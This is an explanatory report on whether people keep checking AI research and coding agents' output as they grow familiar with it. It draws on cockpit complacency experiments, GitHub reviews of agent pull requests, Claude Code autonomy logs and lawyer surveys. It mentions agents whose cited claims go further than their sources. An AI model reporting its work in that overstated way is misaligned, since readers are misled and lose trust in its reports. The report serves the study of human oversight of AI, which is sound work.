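This study is the only one of these experiments that measured whether people could correct an overstated claim, a common fault in research reports. It does not show that people catch more errors with such citations, since Kambhamettu and colleagues planted no errors, or that they check faster, since everyone had the same ten minutes. It also offers no evidence on misplaced confidence. The team did some of the preparation by hand and describes the software as too slow for existing products.

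### What a check has to do

Suppose that 20% of a report's claims lack support, that every cited source exists, and that correct claims always pass a check. After an existence check, 20% of the claims that pass still lack support. A support check that catches 74% of the errors, as people with the full article did, would reduce this to about 6%:

(0.20 × 0.26) ÷ (0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80) ≈ 6%

Reading an explanation that lets people catch only 40% would leave about 13%.

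In these experiments, the programmers who exposed a silent defect had usually asked what could go wrong with a particular requirement and tested for it. A reader of a report can similarly decide, before opening the source, what they would find there if the claim were too strong. For the claim about home visits, they might find a narrower group of patients, a different outcome or a comparison that wasn't randomised. None of these experiments tested that habit directly, but it would make the evidence harder to misread.

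Checkers also need evidence from outside the agent's account of its own work. They could see in the agent's log that it had looked for a child's ticket price, but they could learn that the estimate was wrong only from the aquarium's price list. Links and quoted passages help checkers reach such evidence quickly, but they help less when the agent has read the wrong sources or too few.

An imperfect check can still be worth making. The six-minute check for the funding application saves more time than it takes, on average, if it finds more than one error in five, because 0.05 × 0.2 × 600 = 6 minutes. But a clean result is weaker evidence when checks miss errors. If each check finds only half of the errors, the reader who needed 270 clean checks before skipping the rest would need about 540.

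## Whether checking declines as the tools become familiar

A reader who has checked several hundred of an agent's claims and found them all sound has good reason to check fewer, but one who has checked twenty, or has only confirmed that the links open, may cut back just as much without good reason. A drop in the number of checks therefore doesn't show whether the reader had good reason to check less.

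Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use the term "automation complacency" for reduced monitoring of an automated system that has usually been right. The first experimental evidence of its effects comes from a simulated cockpit.

### What a cockpit experiment predicts

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to notice themselves.

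For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine noticed substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When participants only had to monitor the systems, they noticed failures very well, however reliable the routine was.

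In a 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and novices show it, and simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an imperfect decision aid into error.

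A professional who uses a research agent while writing a brief, answering clients and watching a deadline is in much the same position as the busy participants. The theory predicts that this person will miss more of the agent's errors as its output keeps looking sound, and that long experience with the agent will not prevent this. It predicts much less trouble for someone who sets aside an hour only for checking. But the participants watched a display for minutes, while a professional reads sources over months, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the decline.

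Research agents can also seem more reliable than they are, because the sources they cite now usually exist, even when their claims go further than those sources do. A reader who only confirms that the sources exist could make many checks without finding an error and come to trust the agent, even though this kind of check cannot catch its most common fault. The lawyer who had "never had a problem" with Lexis's Protégé AI may have become confident this way.

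### Studies that return to the same place

No study appears to have tracked over months how lawyers, analysts or academics check AI output. The Asta log analysis compares academics' first queries with their fourth, but four queries are too few for a habit to form.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest study in an academic setting, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. They surveyed students and staff at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents.

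Daily use of AI rose from 52% of respondents in the first survey to 96% in the third, and their average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8. Meanwhile, the share who were confident they could check the answer to a difficult problem fell from 86% to 68%. For complex problems, it fell from 65% to 59%. Both shares had been higher in the second survey than in the first.

Hümmer and colleagues conclude that the hard part of working with AI is shifting from producing answers to verifying them. But they asked people about their ability to verify answers, and did not record whether anyone did so. People who doubt that they can verify an answer might give up, or might look harder for outside help. The fall for difficult problems, from roughly 18 of 21 people to 15 of 22, could easily be chance, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. People also joined and left between surveys,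 and students rose from 43% of the sample to 61%, so some of the change may come from different people answering.

The paper's other results mostly don't measure how people check AI output. The share of respondents who used AI for "checking of correctness" rose from 52% to 70%, but these respondents were using AI to do the checking. By the third survey, the most common way to tackle a hard problem was to think, search the internet, ask ChatGPT and then work on the result. The search came before ChatGPT's answer, so its main purpose can't have been to test that answer. Only three of the 23 respondents chose a sequence in which they searched after asking ChatGPT. The test problems were also mathematical, so people can check the answers by working them out, without reading sources.

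### Code reviewers and agents' code

Software developers leave much better records. On GitHub, a site where developers share and review code, a person or an AI agent can propose a change in a "pull request". A reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment, sometimes on particular lines.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records to look for habituation, a fall in a person's scrutiny as they repeatedly review similar items. They analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each done at least ten reviews.

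As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half the reviews were approvals.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, used the same reviews to examine whether the wording of comments gives early warning of fading attention. Their main figure for approvals is a rise of 6.1 points. This comes from a different comparison of the same data than the 14.5, so it is not a correction of that figure.

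The 6.1-point rise in approval rate is between the first and second halves of each reviewer's reviews, while the 14.5-point rise is between the first tenth and the last. When a rate climbs gradually, the ends differ more than the halves do. The approval rate averaged 29.3% over the first five tenths and 36.7% over the last five, a rise of only 7.4 points. The rise between halves also depends on how much weight busy reviewers get. It is 6.7 points when all reviews are pooled and 6.1 when every reviewer counts equally.

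*Beyond Lexical Metrics* also compares the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, for the 173 people with at least 20 reviews, and finds that the approval rate rose 14.9 points. The smaller figure describes a typical reviewer better, because the median reviewer did 17 reviews and a tenth of those is only one or two decisions. Reviewers also varied widely. In the second half of their reviews, 52% approved more, 28% approved less and 20% did not change.

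### What the code studies ruled out

In the same projects, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This is fairly good evidence that reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since they would then have approved more human code too. However, the data only compare groups of reviewers month by month, because too few individuals had reviewed enough pull requests of both kinds to be compared one by one.

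Smaller pull requests can't explain the rise either, because their median size stayed flat.

The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date. In regressions for 343 individual reviewers, approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly changed with the date. This is only weak evidence against the possibility that approval rose because agents improved over the year, since each reviewer's count rises with the date, and the regression can separate the two only where someone reviewed at an uneven pace.

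Better agents therefore remain a serious explanation for the rise in approvals, and both papers acknowledge that they cannot rule it out. All four agents that *Habituation at the Gate* compares received updates during 2025. The rise was clearly larger than chance only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 points. However, among people who had reviewed several agents, approvals rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin, 8.7 to 9.8 points, which would be odd if only one agent had improved but not if all of them had. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, and so received better code from it.

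*Habituation at the Gate* treats the fall in comments as the best sign that reviewers were looking less closely, arguing that a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Comments often record a fault or a question, so better code would also produce fewer of them, and a reviewer who approves a change has less to say about it. Approvals would therefore rise as comments fell whether the code had improved or reviewers were checking less. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time the request spent waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't measure how long the checking took.

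Reviewers wrote fewer comments with experience, but the comments stayed much the same. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* measured the variety and predictability of the words in 10,104 comments, how often they referred to specific pieces of code, and whether they asked for something. None of these measures declined steadily with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers may have commented less because they found fewer faults, or because they read fewer lines and commented as usual on the faults they noticed.

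The researchers did detect a change with a subtler method, which used a language model to turn each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Each reviewer's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but reviewers did not change in a common direction. Differences in the code under review could explain this as easily as changes in the reviewers' habits. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how specific the comments were, so a manager who relies on the wording of comments to spot a decline in checking will probably notice it late.

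The records show that experienced reviewers approved more of the agents' code. Neither paper measured how many defects got past reviewers, so it is unclear whether the experienced ones should have approved less.

### Giving an agent more freedom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

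Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is reasonable, but others also fit the logs. Automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed a default they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing than others to trust the agent from the start. More experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

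An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught a mistake, either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by cause, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had all the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves.

On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Users therefore seem to supervise less where a mistake may be harder to see, partly because approving each step of a task with hundreds of steps takes too long. These figures rely on classifications by Claude, which sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

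The only figures that compare supervision with results come from the company's own staff. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the success rates are right, the staff had good reason to step in less. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the company's staff may not use its agent as others do.

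A research agent searches without asking for approval at each step, so even its new users work much as experienced Claude Code users do. They can interrupt the search or check the report when it arrives. Anthropic's figures cover interruptions but not whether people examined the finished code, and for a cited report, checking the finished work matters most. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to test. In law, medicine or finance, where checking takes more effort, people may come to trust agents more slowly.

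### Worry among lawyers

Surveys of British lawyers seem to suggest that checking does not decline with familiarity. Dimitrov reports that the share of lawyers worried about inaccurate or invented AI output rose from 57% to 83%, and that use of AI rose from 61% to 94%. Both increases come from LexisNexis surveys, but they are measured from different starting dates.

The 57% dates from January 2024, when only 26% of lawyers used AI at least once a month, according to LexisNexis' *Lawyers cross into the new era of generative AI*. The 61% is from 2025, in LexisNexis' *Two-thirds of UK Lawyers Now Use AI, Yet Firm Culture Slows Progress*. By then worry had already reached 77%, according to LexisNexis' *Why legal AI doesn’t need to be perfect to be powerful* (2025). LexisNexis' *Fast law* and *Integrating AI into legal workflows* cover the surveys in between, and its *Scaling up* (2026) covers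 the latest.

| Survey | Lawyers using AI | Lawyers worried about false output |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 26% (at least monthly) | 57% |
| August to September 2024 | 41% | 76% |
| 2025 | 61% | 77% |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 65% (for legal research) | 82% |
| Mid-2026 | 94% | 83% |

Most of the rise in worry came between the first two surveys, and the question seems to have changed between them. In January 2024, 57% named invented content as one of the biggest hurdles to adopting AI. In September, 76% were concerned about false information from public AI platforms. After that, use more than doubled and worry rose by seven percentage points. The surveys are therefore good evidence that worry did not fall as AI became familiar in the profession, but weaker evidence that familiarity increased it.

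The LexisNexis surveys also can't show whether individual lawyers relaxed. The number of respondents ranged from 543 to 1,225, so LexisNexis did not question the same people each time. Newer users may be more anxious than early users, which could keep average concern high while the early users grew less careful.

The share of lawyers worried about relying too heavily on AI barely changed between September 2024 (50%) and mid-2026 (52%), when one in ten reported depending on AI to do their job. The share who felt more comfortable using AI grounded in legal sources rose from 70% to 81% in the year to mid-2026. If familiarity is making lawyers less careful anywhere, it may be with these tools, which gave false answers to at least 17% of the questions in Magesh and colleagues' 2024 test. LexisNexis, which sells such a tool, described one with "hallucination-free" linked citations when it asked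 about the idea in January 2024, and that wording assumes the problem is solved.

None of these questions covered what lawyers check. Workday's survey comes closer, with 77% of daily AI users saying they review its work at least as carefully as work done by people. These are self-reports from one point in time, so they don't show whether the respondents were more careful when they started. Matching the care given to people's work may also be a low standard. The lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* did not normally vet the citations in drafts from their own brief writers, so treating an AI draft with equal care would have meant not opening any of the cases.

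### When checking less is the right choice

A decline in checking isn't always a mistake. In the funding application, where a wrong claim loses 600 minutes, a six-minute check saves 27 minutes on average if 5% of the claims are wrong. Suppose a new version of the agent gets only 0.5% of them wrong. The check then saves

0.005 × 0.9 × 600 = 2.7 minutes

which is less than the six it takes. A reader who goes on checking every claim loses 3.3 minutes on each, or more than four hours on a report with 80 claims.

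If an error could cost 6,000 minutes, the check would still be worth making even with the better agent.

The reader also has to know that errors have become too rare for checking to be worthwhile. Establishing this takes about 300 sound claims in a row, allowing for the errors that checks miss, and the checks must be able to expose a claim that goes further than its source. In the cockpit simulation, people's monitoring had already worsened after about 20 minutes.

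A reader can check less without stopping altogether, for example by continuing to check ten random claims in each report. With the better agent, this takes an hour and saves 27 minutes on average, a net loss of 33 minutes per report, but it gives the reader a way to notice if the agent gets worse. If an update or a move to an unfamiliar subject returns the error rate to 5%, ten checks have a 37% chance of exposing an error in the first report, and 50 checks over five reports have a 90% chance. A reader who had stopped checking would learn of the change only when a mistake caused trouble.

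### Telling good reasons from complacency

Researchers can't separate the two by measuring only how much people check, because both reduce checking. They also have to measure the errors that remain in the finished work.

In Lijo's model, a reader who checks less by the right amount as an agent improves does not leave errors in more of the finished drafts. This suggests a test, in which a firm has a second person recheck a random sample of finished reports every few months. If readers are checking less, the reduction is justified if the share of reports with errors holds steady or falls, and has gone too far if the share rises. For code, the equivalent measure is the rate of defects found after a project accepts a change, which *Beyond Lexical Metrics* calls the cleanest test of its own result. The second person should not see the first reader's verdicts, because *Complacency and bias in human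 use of automation* found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

The recheck also helps teams interpret a long run of approvals. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends flagging such runs for a second look. A run of 100 approvals is normal if the agent's error rate is 0.5%, since a reader who catches nine errors in ten would have a 64% chance of producing one. If the recheck puts the error rate at 5%, that chance falls to 1%, and the reader has almost certainly not been checking properly.

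The paper also suggests rotating reviewers and showing them how their approval rates compare with later defects, but it tests none of these measures. For research reports, rotation could replace a reader who knows the subject with one who doesn't.

Another sign is whether a person checks more again when the stakes rise, the subject is new or the agent changes. A reader who had good reasons to check less will do so, but a complacent one probably won't. The evidence on this is discouraging but thin. People in *The Decision to Verify* were no more likely to open outside pages when the chatbot was wrong, and the few programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues could compare seemed to relax again after a single task with correct code.

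The most direct test would follow the same lawyers or analysts for six months, log which sources they open, and plant similar errors in their agents' reports at the start and end. Planted errors can be kept equally frequent and hard to spot, whereas real errors become rarer as agents improve, so finding fewer real errors is weak evidence that readers are checking less carefully. Researchers would have to count separately the planted errors in claims that readers checked, because a reader who sensibly checks fewer claims will miss more planted errors overall but should still recognise those in the claims they check.

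Planting errors could also change the behaviour under study. People in the cockpit simulation stayed more alert when the routine's reliability varied, and readers who kept finding planted mistakes might stay alert for the same reason. Comparing them with a second group who saw planted errors only in the sixth month would show how large this effect was.
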